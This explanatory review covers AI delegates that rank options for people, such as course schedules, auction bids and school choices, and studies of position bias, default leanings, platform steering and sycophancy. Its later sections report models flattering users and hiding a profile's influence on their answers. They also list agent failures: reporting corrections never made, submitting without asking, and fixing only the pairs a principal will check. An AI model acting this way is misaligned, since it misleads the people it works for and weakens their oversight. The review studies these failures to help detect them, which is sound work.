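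The mistakes reduced the benefit of the new procedure. According to the scores, it gave 79 students a better schedule and 35 a worse one than Wharton's existing auction, in which students bid points for courses. When the students compared the two schedules directly, 56 consistently preferred the one from the new procedure and 42 the one from the auction. Studies that judge an assignment by the same utilities that produced it, as Rusak and colleagues did when they measured welfare, may therefore overstate its benefit.

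The new procedure still outperformed the auction, and Wharton adopted it in 2013. The school kept the same form but trained students to express how strong their preferences were and let them see many more than their top ten schedules. The share of students satisfied with their schedule rose from 45% in the auction's last year to 64% in the new procedure's first year.

### An auction delegate that guesses the missing values

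A language model might make this easier because it can tell from course descriptions that Negotiation and Bargaining overlap, or ask a student about it in ordinary words. In *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies*, Huang, Lock and colleagues (2025) tested language models in simulated auctions for bundles of up to six items, such as tablets, styluses and headphones. Each bidder had a delegate, which the paper calls a proxy, that asked questions and bid on the bidder's behalf.

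The proxies submit what economists call XOR bids (short for "exclusive or"). A bid lists some bundles with a value for each, and a simple rule gives the value of every other bundle:

value of a bundle = highest value of any listed bundle that it contains

If Gita listed only her four single courses, this rule would correctly value Negotiation and Bargaining together at 90, but it would also value Negotiation and Statistics at 90, when they are worth 150 to her. Adding up scores makes the opposite mistakes because it treats courses as independent by default, whereas an XOR bid treats them as substitutes. An XOR bid can describe any preferences in which extra items never reduce a bundle's value, but the list may have to be very long. Gita would have to list five of her six schedules separately.

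In each round of the auction, the auctioneer collects a bid from every proxy and finds the allocation with the highest total value, along with prices to support it. Each proxy then reports whether its bidder is happy with the result at those prices. If not, the proxy updates the bid and the auctioneer runs another round.

The standard proxy, which uses no language model, learns one bundle at a time. Suppose a bidder would rather have a tablet, a stylus and headphones than the bundle on offer, and values all three together at $400. The proxy asks what the tablet and stylus would be worth without the headphones. If the answer is still $400, it drops the headphones and asks the same about the stylus. It ends up with the smallest bundle worth $400 and adds that to the bid. This method eventually learns the bidder's values exactly, but it takes many questions.

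Huang and colleagues compared it with three proxies built on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. They counted how many exchanges with each bidder the auction needed to reach 75% of the highest possible total value.

| Proxy | Exchanges needed |
|---|---|
| Standard method | 10 |
| Language model chooses which bundle to ask about | about 10 |
| Language model also guesses the values of other bundles | 4 |
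| Same, but begins with an open-ended question about the bidder's preferences | 2 |

The best design therefore needed a fifth as many exchanges as the standard method. Letting the model choose the questions made little difference by itself. Most of the reduction came from guessing the values of bundles the bidder had never mentioned. This is imputation, and it carries the risks described in the previous section.

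However, the proxy in this auction multiplies every value it guesses by 0.75, but counts the bidder's stated values in full. A bundle that it guesses is worth $100 enters the bid at $75. This makes the bidder less likely to pay more for a bundle than it is worth to them. It also means that a guessed bundle must look at least a third more valuable than a stated one to rank above it. A rank-order list has no such discount, so a guess can take line 3 as easily as a preference the principal stated.

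A fourth design, the hybrid proxy, gradually replaces the guesses with exact answers. It starts with the open-ended question and guesses values for ten rounds, then switches to the standard item-by-item method. After the switch, it multiplies the guessed values by 0.95 each round, so after 45 rounds they have about a tenth of their original weight. For the first 50 exchanges, the hybrid estimated the bidder's preferences more accurately than the standard proxy did. It took about ten exchanges longer to learn them exactly, partly because the language model sometimes wasted questions.

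No people took part in these auctions; GPT-4o mini played all 27 bidders and their proxies. It first wrote a description of each bidder, then revised it for consistency, added dollar values for particular bundles and explained how the bidder would value the rest. Few real bidders could describe their preferences so completely. The same model then turned the description into the bidder's "true" values, so the proxy had to predict the values another copy of the model would infer from a similar text. If both copies misjudged how much a stylus adds to a tablet in the same way, the experiment would score the mistake as correct.

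Huang and colleagues checked that Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, assigned similar values when given the same descriptions. This shows that two models interpret a description similarly, but not that the descriptions resemble real people's preferences. They leave tests with human bidders to future work, so the result is good evidence that guessing can reduce the number of questions, but little evidence of how faithful the guesses would be to a person.

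### Answering 300 comparisons for a student

Huang and colleagues also point to a parallel project on course allocation, in which students fill in a form like Wharton's and write one description of what they want. A statistical model learns each student's preferences from the form. A language model then reads the description and, in the student's place, answers roughly 300 questions like "Would this student prefer schedule A or schedule B?" The statistical model learns from these answers too, and its predictions determine which schedule the student gets.

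The language model was right about 72% of the time, so the researchers had to keep more than a quarter of wrong answers from doing too much damage. When a statistical model gives probability *p* to an answer it then receives, the usual training penalty is −log *p*. This grows without limit as *p* approaches zero, so a few wrong answers can distort a model that was right to expect the opposite. The researchers instead used a penalty that can never exceed 1/*q*:

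penalty = (1 − *p*<sup>*q*</sup>) ÷ *q*, with *q* between 0 and 1

An answer that conflicts with everything else known about the student then has limited influence. With this penalty, the delegate's answers raised the value of the student's schedule by 19% over using the form alone, compared with 8% with the usual penalty.

The best method for choosing questions draws two plausible versions of the student's preferences and compares the favourite schedule of each, which concentrates the questions on schedules the student might want. Choosing questions at random gave about half the improvement. When the language model answered without first reasoning step by step, its accuracy fell to 60% and the gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

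The delegate helped on average, but 26% of the simulated students got a worse schedule than they would have from the form alone. When the researchers halved the simulated students' tendency to make mistakes on the form, the gain shrank to 4%, which could have been due to chance.

These students were simulated too. A computer program generated their preferences and the mistakes on their forms, and a language model wrote their descriptions. This is a harder test than having the same language model generate the preferences and then predict them. But the descriptions probably contained more useful information than real students would provide. In the lottery experiment, people left useful details out of their own instructions.

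A modest loss of accuracy could wipe out the benefit. The researchers also tested artificial delegates that made random mistakes at a fixed rate. Delegates right 60% of the time improved schedules by 4%, while those right 55% of the time made them 14% worse. If real students' descriptions lowered accuracy from 72% to the high fifties, students might do better with no delegate. Newer models would probably start with higher accuracy (a pilot with OpenAI's o1 exceeded 80%), but they can't recover what a student leaves out of the description.

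### Ranking by the best single item

A delegate that knows only how a student ranks single courses can't tell whether the student would prefer their 1st, 2nd, 8th, 9th and 10th choices to their 3rd through 7th. It would need to ask or find out how strongly the student feels. About 23% of the Wharton comparisons that involved no bonus or penalty couldn't be settled from the ranking alone.

*Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* found that when a ranking of single items didn't settle which of two bundles was better, all four models tested nearly always chose the bundle with the best single item. If both bundles had the same best item, the rule was to compare the next best, just as words with the same first letter are alphabetized by their second. The models followed this rule in at least 80% of cases, whether the ranking was complete, was incomplete or contained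 ties.

All four models also followed the rule when one bundle was much larger. They always chose a single highly ranked item over a bundle of lower-ranked ones, even when the bundle held more than 20. The ranking doesn't show that the person would make that choice, though someone might well prefer one excellent course to 20 mediocre ones. In a separate check of their explanations, the models described the rule as an assumption in at most 17% of answers and usually applied it without comment.

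For Gita, the rule gets ten of the 15 pairs wrong, one more than adding up the scores does. It puts Negotiation and Bargaining first, because they are her two highest-scoring courses, and Statistics and Forecasting last.

The rule can do more damage when it ranks full timetables. Suppose Gita now must choose five of 25 courses and wants a balanced schedule, with courses she likes spread from Monday to Thursday. Her favourite course appears in 10,626 of the 53,130 possible schedules. The rule ranks all of these above the other 42,504, including the one made up of her second to sixth favourites.

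Under Wharton's procedure, she might have 5,000 points to spend. Say her favourite course costs 4,600, her next five cost 1,000 each, and the four she likes least cost 100 each. She can afford either her second to sixth favourites, which meet across the week, or her favourite and the bottom four, which all meet on Monday and Tuesday. A delegate that follows the rule will get her the Monday and Tuesday schedule. The procedure has worked as intended, since the delegate ranked this schedule highest of those she can afford.

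A real delegate would usually know more than a ranking of single courses. If Gita said she wanted her classes spread over the week, the delegate would have a reason to depart from the rule, but the experiment doesn't show whether it would do so. The danger is greatest when she never mentions this preference, perhaps because the delegate asked only which courses she liked. The delegate could ask her to choose between two realistic schedules, one with her favourite course and one without it but better overall. Her answer would show how much she would give up for that course, which a ranking of single courses can't show.

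### Testing bundle delegates on people

Rusak and colleagues used descriptions written by real people, but each person received a single task, so their results don't show whether a model can identify which tasks go well together. Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing bundles in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*. They showed GPT-5.4 and a broad sample of Americans pairs of life stories that differed in things like income, length of life and working conditions, and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. The model's choices helped predict people's, which suggests that its choices partly reflect how people weigh several things at once. But the study didn't test whether it could choose for a particular person.

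Budish and Kessler's experiment offers a way to test a delegate on individuals. Real students could describe what they want, let the delegate rank the schedules, and then choose between pairs of schedules without seeing its ranking. They could also fill in Wharton's form, so researchers could check whether the delegate matched their choices more often than the scores they gave on the form did. The most useful pairs would have the best single course in one schedule and the better balance of courses in the other, because they would make it easiest to detect a delegate that relied on the shortcut.

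## The model's own leanings in the list

If Gita ranks only single courses, her delegate orders her schedules by a rule she never gave it. Models also lean towards particular options, and these leanings can determine the ranking where a person's description doesn't. The default list is the ranking a model gives when it has no information about the person. A delegate whose list stays close to the default may have learned little about the person, or the person may have ordinary tastes. A tester needs to know the default list before investigating which is true.

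### Measuring a default list

To find the default list, a tester gives the delegate its usual prompt and options but leaves out everything about the principal. Because the answer can depend on the wording of the prompt and the order of the options, the tester rewords the prompt and shuffles the options before each run, then counts how often each option ranks above each of the others. The rewordings should all ask the same question, since asking what the model likes and asking what would suit most people can produce very different lists.

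In *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*, Bito, Ren and He (2026) combine such counts into a single list. They sort the options by how often each one beats the others, then swap pairs until no swap brings the list closer to the individual runs. The counts also show how consistently the model orders each pair. If it puts South above West in 95% of runs, it has a clear default for that pair, but at 52% the order is close to arbitrary.

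Suppose Hana is choosing among five degree programmes and tells her delegate only that she wants to work with patients. A tester has the delegate rank the programmes three times, once with no description of Hana, once with her statement and once with the statement that she doesn't want to work with patients.

| Rank | No description | Wants to work with patients | Doesn't want to work with patients | Hana's own order |
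|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Law | Nursing | Law | Nursing |
| 2 | Economics | Pharmacy | Economics | Pharmacy |
| 3 | Pharmacy | Law | History | History |
| 4 | Nursing | Economics | Pharmacy | Law |
| 5 | History | History | Nursing | Economics |

Hana's description reversed five of the ten pairs in the default list by moving nursing above pharmacy, and both of them above law and economics. The other five pairs kept their default order, but her description still bears on two of them. Nursing and pharmacy were already above history in the default list, and the opposite description put them below it. The other three pairs, those among law, economics and history, kept the same order in all three lists, so their order comes from the model.

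The delegate's list agrees with Hana's on eight of the ten pairs, while the default list agrees on three. The delegate is right on all seven pairs that her description affects, but wrong on two of the other three, because Hana would rather study history than law or economics. An overall score of 80% would not show this difference.

### The order in which options arrive

Bito and colleagues showed three small open-weight models people's past choices and had the models recommend films and books to them. Each model ranked the same options 20 times, with the options listed in a different order each time. The researchers calculated the rankings from the models' probabilities instead of generating text, so only the input order could change the result. With 25 options, the average Kendall's τ between two rankings was 0.58 to 0.70, depending on the model and the dataset. On average, two rankings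 of the same options for the same person therefore ordered 45 to 63 of the 300 pairs differently.

The first options don't always benefit. One of these models was more likely to put a film in its top five if the film came late in the input. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) found the opposite when models chose from up to 160 options. Their choices moved towards the start of the list as the number of options grew, although the correct answers did not. The pattern persisted when the earliest options had the highest numbers, so a preference for low numbers doesn't explain it. In *Ranked by Position* (2026), researchers moved one film through every input position without reordering the others. The film's average rank in the output varied by about three places, and it ranked highest when it came early but not first.

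Larger models also show position bias. The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) lists a test on which the best of 27 models had an "order flip" rate of 19.8% in April 2026.

If a delegate always receives the options alphabetically, or by last year's cutoff score, it may favour the same options for every applicant. Shuffling turns that bias into random error, which averaging reduces. When Bito and colleagues combined three shuffled runs, τ rose to between 0.72 and 0.80. It rose to between 0.76 and 0.83 when the model picked its top option, removed it and reshuffled the rest, but this needed 25 runs.

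Another method estimated the effect of each input position and corrected for it. It was the best method at getting a relevant item into the top five, and in the case the researchers plotted, it gave early and late positions more equal chances. But its rankings of the same options barely agreed with one another (τ below 0.13). A test that checked only for average differences between positions would have missed this inconsistency.

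### Acclaim, popularity and brand

Shuffling doesn't remove a model's leanings towards the options themselves. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (Jee and Shaw, 2026) measured such leanings for 200 films. Eighty were critics' favourites that weren't among the biggest box-office earners, 80 were hits that critics hadn't put on their lists, and 40 were both. It tested a large and a small model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and Mistral. Each model made 20,000 choices between two films, shown in random order with only their titles and years.

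From these choices, Jee and Shaw estimated a strength for every film using the Bradley-Terry model, in which

chance that film *i* beats film *j* = strength of *i* ÷ (strength of *i* + strength of *j*)

A film with a strength of 3 should therefore beat one with a strength of 1 three times out of four.

All eight models favoured the critics' films over the hits. The critics' films won from 66% of these contests with Claude Haiku 4.5 to 88% with GPT-5.4. In every family, the larger model favoured the critics' films more strongly, by 7 to 17.5 percentage points. Ranking by popularity would have favoured the hits, since the typical hit had about 12 times as many IMDb votes as the typical critics' film.

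IMDb users also gave the critics' films higher ratings, so some of this leaning may match what audiences like, but user ratings don't account for all of it. The critics' films were 0.97 standard deviations ahead of the hits in estimated strength before any adjustment, and still 0.70 ahead after Jee and Shaw adjusted for user ratings, number of votes and period.

Jee and Shaw found that the four large models ranked films similarly across three wordings of a question about their own taste, but differently when asked for a recommendation. The three wordings asked which film the model preferred, which it liked more and which was closer to its taste. The rankings from these wordings had correlations of 0.84 to 0.88, about as high as between repeated runs of a single wording. When a fourth prompt asked which film the model would recommend to a general audience, the rankings had a correlation of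 only 0.26 to 0.31 with the others. Roughly 17% of pairs are in opposite order at a correlation of 0.85 and 40% at 0.28, compared with 50% for two unrelated lists.

So a model can have more than one default list. Jee and Shaw find this partly reassuring, because it suggests that models may not impose critics' tastes when they recommend films to the public. But they point out that many requests, such as "what is worth seeing?", don't make clear which kind of answer the person wants. A delegate faces the same ambiguity if an applicant asks for "the best" universities. Jee and Shaw tested only films, so we don't know whether models favour prestigious degrees over popular ones in the same way.

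Models somewhat favor popular options. In the film study, films with more votes tended to rank higher than otherwise similar films, though the effect shrank by more than half once the researchers accounted for ratings. *The Mental World of Large Language Models in Recommendation* (2025) compared models' errors on popular and less popular items and concluded that the bias was still present. However, *Mitigating Popularity Bias in Counterfactual Explanations using Large Language Models* (2025) cites work showing that recommenders built on language models have less popularity bias than traditional ones, and that careful prompting reduces it further. A delegate could therefore be an improvement for someone who would otherwise rely on a platform's recommendations.

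Latent Space's *Frontier AEO tracker* (2026) examines which software products models recommend. It ran 161 buying scenarios, each in six phrasings, through seven combinations of a model and its tools. It found that one product was the dominant first choice across all the models in 28 of the 161 categories. For coding agents, Claude models leaned towards Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's models towards OpenAI's Codex, although GPT models sometimes recommended Claude. Each combination answered each phrasing only once, and the combinations had different search tools, so some of the differences may come from what the models happened to find.

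### Shopping for a typical person

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) came close to measuring which option a delegate ranks first by default. They asked AI agents running on Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to buy one of eight products from a mock online shop. The agents were buying for someone with no particular requirements, and had to judge what would suit "a typical person". The researchers shuffled the products' positions between runs so that page position would not skew each product's share of purchases. The agents often favoured a few products and ignored others entirely.

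The researchers also varied prices, ratings, review counts and labels at random to measure the effect of each. Position had a large effect. A product that Claude chose 4.5% of the time in the bottom right corner was chosen about five times as often in the second or third column of the top row. With Claude and GPT-4.1, a seller whose product moved from the second row to the first could roughly double its price without losing sales. With Gemini, the seller could raise the price by 17%. Position still mattered when the agents received a plain text list, where the best place was first for Claude and GPT-4.1 but third for Gemini.

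Telling the agents to ignore the options' positions in the list made no significant difference for Claude or GPT-4.1 and only partly helped with Gemini. Developers of AI delegates should therefore shuffle the options instead of relying on such an instruction.

During the study, Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the final one. The products were the same, but the agent's most frequent choices of office lamp and toilet paper changed, and some products' shares fell by about 25 percentage points. Being in the top row went from a slight disadvantage to a clear advantage. Gemini's preference for the top row then grew between August and late September 2025 without another version change, while Claude and GPT-4.1 stayed much the same. An applicant who gives the same service the same description a few weeks later could therefore get a different list, so testers need to measure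 the default regularly as well as after each update.

The project's poster, which features Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, also reports that different models favour different products and positions, and that demand may concentrate on a few sellers.

Sellers can also influence the default. Allouah and colleagues had a second AI rewrite one product's description to appeal to the shopping agent, without inventing any features. Three quarters of the rewrites made no significant difference, but one raised a mousepad's share of GPT-4.1's choices by 21.8 percentage points. A university might move up delegates' lists in the same way by rewriting its course descriptions, at least with some models.

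These experiments measured only which product the agents put first, not how they would order the other seven or whether real shoppers would have chosen better.

### Where the description runs out

Defaults matter most in the middle of a long list. Suppose a delegate scores each programme for how well it fits Hana's description, then adds a smaller score of its own. If nursing scores 9 for fit and law and history both score 2, an extra point for law puts it above history but still below nursing. The programmes at the top of a list usually fit the description for clear reasons, and those at the bottom usually conflict with it, but the description hardly distinguishes many of the programmes in between.

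*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, reports that position bias is also strongest when the options are of similar quality. When Jee and Shaw repeated questions, the answers that changed were mostly about films of similar strength.

The shopping experiments show that a stated preference can displace a default. Under the original prompt, a 10% price cut raised a product's odds of being selected by about 20%. When Allouah and colleagues told the agents to ignore position and prioritise price, the same cut raised the odds by 81% to 165%, depending on the model. Ratings, reviews and the shop's own endorsement had less influence, though some position bias remained. But when two products cost the same, an instruction about price gives the agent no basis for choosing between them, so the model's other leanings can determine the choice.

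The importance of the middle of the list depends on the market. When most people get one of their top choices, as in the simulations by Rusak and colleagues, errors further down rarely affect them. But a gaokao applicant may fill the first 20 lines with ambitious choices and miss them all. The highest-ranked realistic option with room then admits the student, and the model's default may have determined which of those options came first.

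### Delegates supplied by the platform

The leanings described so far may all be accidents of training. A platform that supplies its own delegate can also choose a default that serves itself, such as favouring its own products or options that pay it a commission. Shahidi and colleagues expect the effects of AI agents to depend heavily on whether they work within one platform or across several.

Experiments have shown that a platform could steer even an outside delegate. Allouah and colleagues put an "Overall Pick" label on a randomly chosen product in a mock shop. If an agent would otherwise have bought the product 10% of the time, the label raised that rate to 24% with Claude, 20% with GPT-4.1 and 43% with Gemini. A "Sponsored" label lowered it to 8–9%. The experiments don't show that any real platform has steered agents this way.

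Companies have also tried to keep rival agents off their platforms. In January 2026, Meta restricted other companies' chatbots on WhatsApp's business interface, which left Meta AI as the only assistant there. PPC Land (2026) reports that by June the European Commission had ordered Meta to restore access while its investigation continued. Envisioning reports that Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over agents that shopped through Amazon accounts, while Amazon promoted its own shopping tools. These disputes are about who may supply the delegate, and they aren't evidence that the platforms' own assistants rank options unfairly.

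A platform's interests and its customers' can also coincide. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) cites a study in which assistants supplied by sellers increased sales and reduced returns. The drop in returns suggests that the assistants weren't just persuading people to buy things they didn't want.

Warnings that platforms will bias their delegates' rankings are still mostly predictions. In July 2026, France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, published an opinion on the market for AI agents. Forkast reports that the authority identified a risk of companies favouring their own services. It recommended watching how agents rank what they present to users, but didn't accuse any company of breaking the law. At the time, product recommendations were available in France, but automated buying wasn't yet.

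The authority also put 550 shopping questions to ChatGPT and Gemini and recorded which websites they used. On questions about finding a product, Gemini visited YouTube, which Google owns, more than any other site, in 19.4% of cases. ChatGPT visited Reddit in 87.4% of cases but cited it in only 1%. The authority said the results were illustrative and not statistically significant. They also cover only sources, so they can't show whether either assistant favoured particular products.

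Advertising gives companies a motive to steer what their assistants recommend. OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in January 2026, though an advert beside an answer doesn't show that the answer has changed. Perplexity abandoned its own tests because it feared losing users' trust, and Anthropic announced that Claude would stay free of adverts.

A tester could look for steering by creating pairs of options that are identical except for the platform's stake in them. If the default list consistently ranks the platform's own version higher, the difference can't be due to quality. The same test would work for a delegate supplied by a school district, which may want to fill its unpopular schools. Without such a test, it is hard to distinguish steering from ordinary error. For example, the parent in the Chinese interviews who complained of unpopular programmes may have used a tool that only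 matched scores to cutoffs.

### When a default beats a tired guess

A sensible default may still be better than the order a tired person would submit. People who rank long lists leave many options near their starting positions, so they have a position bias too. Models' general knowledge also helps. In the lottery experiment, even the agent that knew nothing about the person did much better than a coin toss. A default should help most when nearly everyone has the same preference, or when the applicant lacks information about the options. Someone who has never heard of a college might be glad for a delegate to consider its dropout rate.

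This argument is weaker for people with unusual tastes. The default list agreed with Hana on three of ten pairs, while a random order would get five right on average. A default also fails the same kinds of people every time, whereas tired people's mistakes vary, and it adds to the loss of variety that comes with filling in people's preferences. The argument also doesn't support leanings unrelated to the options' merits. If an update changes which lamp the model ranks best for a typical person, at least one version was wrong or the choice was arbitrary.

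Researchers could test the claim by asking people to rank a long list in one sitting and getting the model's default ranking of the same options. A few days later, participants would pick one option from each of several pairs in the middle of the list that the two rankings put in opposite order. To support the claim, their choices would have to match the model's ranking more than half the time. If the choices were independent, about 800 would give an 80% chance of detecting a true split of 55 to 45. Several choices from one person carry less information than the same number from different people, so the study would need somewhat more than 800.

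The same pairs could test two more lists. One would follow a simple rule, such as the average order given by earlier applicants. If it did as well as the model's default, applicants could use the rule instead, which is easier to inspect and wouldn't change with a software update. The other would be the list the delegate makes using the person's description, which would show how much the description improved on the default. Researchers should report results separately for participants whose tastes are furthest from the average, because a default could be better overall than the guesses people make when tired, but worse for these participants.

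## Sycophantic lists, and how to check a list before it is submitted

A model's default leanings affect every applicant in much the same way, whereas sycophancy, a model's tendency to say what its user seems to want to hear, depends on who is asking and how they react. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) found that researchers apply the word to behaviours as different as agreeing with a false claim and praising the user too much. For rankings, a more specific definition is useful: a list is sycophantic if the principal's approval, displeasure or self-image has changed the order by more than the information in those signals justifies.

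Sycophancy is harder to judge for preferences than for facts, because Ana's annoyance at a list may well mean the list is wrong, while someone's annoyance that Canberra is the capital of Australia shouldn't change the answer. *BASIL* (2025) compares how far a model's estimates move with how far they should move under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. The same comparison works for a pair of schools. Suppose that, before Ana reacts to its draft, the delegate is 70% sure she prefers South to West.

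| Ana's remark | How likely she is to say it if she prefers West, compared with South | Chance that she prefers South, after the remark |
|---|---|---|
| "I hate applying to schools." | Equally likely | 70% |
| "I'm not sure about this list." | Twice as likely | 54% |
| "I couldn't face the bus ride to South every day." | Six times as likely | 28% |

Only the remark about the bus should put West above South. Her doubt about the list makes the delegate less sure but doesn't justify reversing the pair, so it should ask what is bothering her. If it had initially been only 60% sure, the same doubt would put West ahead, at 57%. The order would then be close to a guess, so the delegate would have even more reason to ask.

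### Drafts, latest remarks and self-images

Many applicants will bring a draft ranking, and a delegate that returns it almost unchanged may be respecting an order the applicant considered or copying one the applicant never thought about. People who ranked 50 tasks for Rusak and colleagues left much of the middle near its starting order, so the lower lines of a draft may reflect few real preferences.

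Praising the draft probably makes copying more likely, judging by how models give feedback. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had GPT-5.4-mini comment on arguments, mathematical work and poems, with and without a remark from the user. Excluding ties, the feedback was more positive than without the remark in 94.7% of comparisons when the user said they really liked the work, and in 2.2% when they said they really disliked it. A model that ignored such remarks would score about 50% in both cases.

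A delegate can also give too much weight to whatever the principal said last. A late remark should count when it corrects an earlier one, but not just because it is recent. If an applicant spends 20 minutes describing a wish to work in healthcare and then mentions a cousin who enjoys law, law shouldn't move to the top of the list. In *When Context Changes* (2026), researchers asked models for a person's current preference after a conversation that included a clearly labelled outdated one. Moving the outdated preference closer to the question raised the share of wrong answers that repeated it from 14.8% to 36.7% for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. GPT-4o never made this mistake. *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) found that five models gave in more often to a claim attributed to an authority when it came at the end of the prompt than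 at the beginning. For the most resistant model, the difference was only 2.6 percentage points. Stronger models may be less sensitive to order, but a tester can check by rearranging the remarks.

Finally, a delegate may rank options to suit the image that the principal presents. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) calls the excessive mirroring of a user's viewpoint "perspective sycophancy". For example, if Hana describes herself as ambitious, her delegate might rank law above nursing even though she has said she wants to work with patients. The delegate may also make that image more flattering. In Fell's study of household energy agents, a model's descriptions of participants tended to be positive, and people often toned them down. One man doubted that he was as environmentally responsible as the model had described him.

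In *The Price of Agreement*, Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly a user's profile can influence a model's answer. They asked models questions about companies' financial filings, then either disputed the answer or supplied a profile of the user, with beliefs and habits that pointed to a wrong answer.

| | Correct, no pressure | Correct after the user disputes the answer | Correct with a misleading profile | Wrong answers with the profile that didn't acknowledge its influence |
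|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 87% | 91% | 49% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89% | 83% | 55% | 58% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83% | 71% | 24% | 52% |

The profile did far more damage than open disagreement, and the models often didn't mention the profile. These questions had factual answers, so the profile should have had no effect, whereas a delegate is supposed to use what it knows about its principal. The study therefore shows how strongly a profile can influence a model, but not how often that influence spoils a ranking. Even irrelevant details can have some influence. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) gives the example of a user who likes a lively home full of people and asks about shopping for a moody cat. With the preference for a lively home in memory, the model became much more likely to use words such as "reunion" in its answer about the cat.

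### Sycophantic advice and the decisions that follow

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) report more reassuring results on sycophantic advice in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. They asked 1,510 Americans to make decisions such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with GPT-5.2 or GPT-4o. On average, 62% of the considerations the models raised supported the participant's leaning. The researchers sent the same opening messages to 102 other models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, and every one gave more supporting considerations than opposing ones. They found no upward trend in this tendency since 2024.

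Yet the conversations narrowed the gap between the choices of people who leaned in opposite directions by about a fifth. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had expected the gap to widen. When Conlon and Schwardmann told the models to be more supportive, the supporting share rose to 77% and the gap barely narrowed. They suggest that people learn something useful from the advice and allow for its usual degree of flattery.

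Someone who reads three arguments for law can discount them before deciding. A principal has less opportunity to do that when a delegate writes the whole list, because a matching procedure takes the submitted order as it stands. The reassuring result for advice may therefore not apply to delegation.

### The missing test

No published study appears to have measured sycophancy in the rank-order lists that delegates submit. Conlon and Schwardmann's method, which keeps the task the same and changes only the stated leaning, could be adapted to do so. A tester could write notes for a fictional applicant that settle the order of 50 programmes, for instance by laboratory rating, with ties broken by journey time. The delegate would receive these notes and a draft list with 100 of the 1,225 pairs of programmes in the wrong order. The applicant would say they really like the draft in one version, say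 they dislike it in another, and make no comment in a third.

The facts are the same in all three versions, so the final list should be too. If ten of the draft's errors remain when the applicant makes no comment and 40 remain when they praise it, the praise accounts for 30. Dislike could lead the delegate to reverse pairs that were right in the draft, so the tester should count those too. Praise might mean that the applicant has changed their mind about what matters, so it would be reasonable for the delegate to point out the conflict and ask, but not to copy the errors without comment.

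A delegate that ignored everything its principal said about the draft would do perfectly on these versions. To check that the list changes when it should, the tester therefore needs a fourth version, in which the applicant says that journey time now matters more than laboratories. Repeating each version with the programmes shuffled would show how much the lists vary by chance.

The test can cover the other forms of sycophancy with small changes. To detect whether the delegate gives too much weight to the latest remark, the tester can reorder the remarks. For self-image, the tester can follow *Measuring and Mitigating Identity-Cue Preference Drift in LLM-based Recommender Systems* (2026), which compares rankings based on a person's history with rankings made after adding one sentence about the person's identity. The paper also rewords the instructions without adding information to measure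 how much of the change comes from wording alone.

### Why approval is a weak check

Asking the principal whether a list looks right may not catch its errors, because people can miss them and may prefer a less accurate assistant. Wu's participants failed to notice most of the swapped answers. Naveed and Fain randomly assigned 200 people to discuss policy questions with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, including one instructed to put accuracy above agreement. In a separate test in which a simulated user kept pressing for wrong answers, this version ended up right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary model. Yet participants were less satisfied with it (3.76 out of 5, compared with 4.41) and trusted it less.

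The ratings and the accuracy scores came from different tasks, so these people weren't knowingly choosing wrong answers. They may have disliked the accurate version's tone. Still, a delegate that points out a conflict between two of its principal's wishes may get a lower rating than one that doesn't mention it.

People do reward quality more than flattery. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* analyses about 50,000 votes in which people compared replies from two models. After adjusting for each model's overall strength, a reply that was one standard deviation more sycophantic had 12% better odds of winning, while one that was one standard deviation better at achieving the user's goal had 28% better odds. Against an otherwise equal reply, they would win 53% and 56% of the time, respectively. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants even found the more flattering version slightly less useful. Approval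 is therefore some evidence of quality, but it is not enough to find a mistake on line 60.

Helping to build a delegate can make its principal trust it too much. Ten of Fell's 12 participants strongly agreed that their agent represented them well, despite its mixed record on new scenarios. Fell attributes this partly to the interview. When an agent's answer was badly off, the process updated the agent's description and ran the same scenario again, so most people saw their agent get things right by the end, but they never saw how it did on the new scenarios. People also tend to accept general statements as personal ones (the Barnum effect), value things they have helped to make, and agree with answers that make them look considerate. Fell calls this combination an "overtrust engine".

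Some participants preferred the agent's answer to their own and changed their minds. That can be an improvement, but it makes approval harder to interpret, because the person may have moved towards the agent. In one of the new scenarios, the proposal was to charge electric cars more slowly when renewable power was scarce. Whenever an agent and its principal took opposite sides, the agent supported the proposal. No participant could have spotted this pattern from their own agent alone. However, many participants had no settled views on such unfamiliar questions, so their later answers aren't a perfect standard. In the lottery experiment, people were also poor judges of which agent predicted them better.

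### Failures that principals may not notice

Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) look more broadly at what goes wrong when people delegate in *Babysitting AI Agents*. They searched 163,487 Reddit posts for cases in which an agent did a task in a way its user didn't expect, and found 6,623. They sorted these into 23 categories in seven groups and called the taxonomy MANDATE, an acronym of the groups' names. The last column of the table below applies each group to ranked lists, with examples that don't come from the posts.

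| Group | Share of reported failures | Possible example in a ranked list |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | The delegate reports a correction that it never made |
| Autonomy boundary failure | 15.7% | It submits the list without asking |
| Social norm violation | 6.8% | It agrees that a draft is fine despite evidence that it isn't |
| Deceptive optimization | 1.9% | It fixes only the pairs that it expects the principal to check |
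| Adherence failure | 26.8% | It includes colleges that the principal ruled out |
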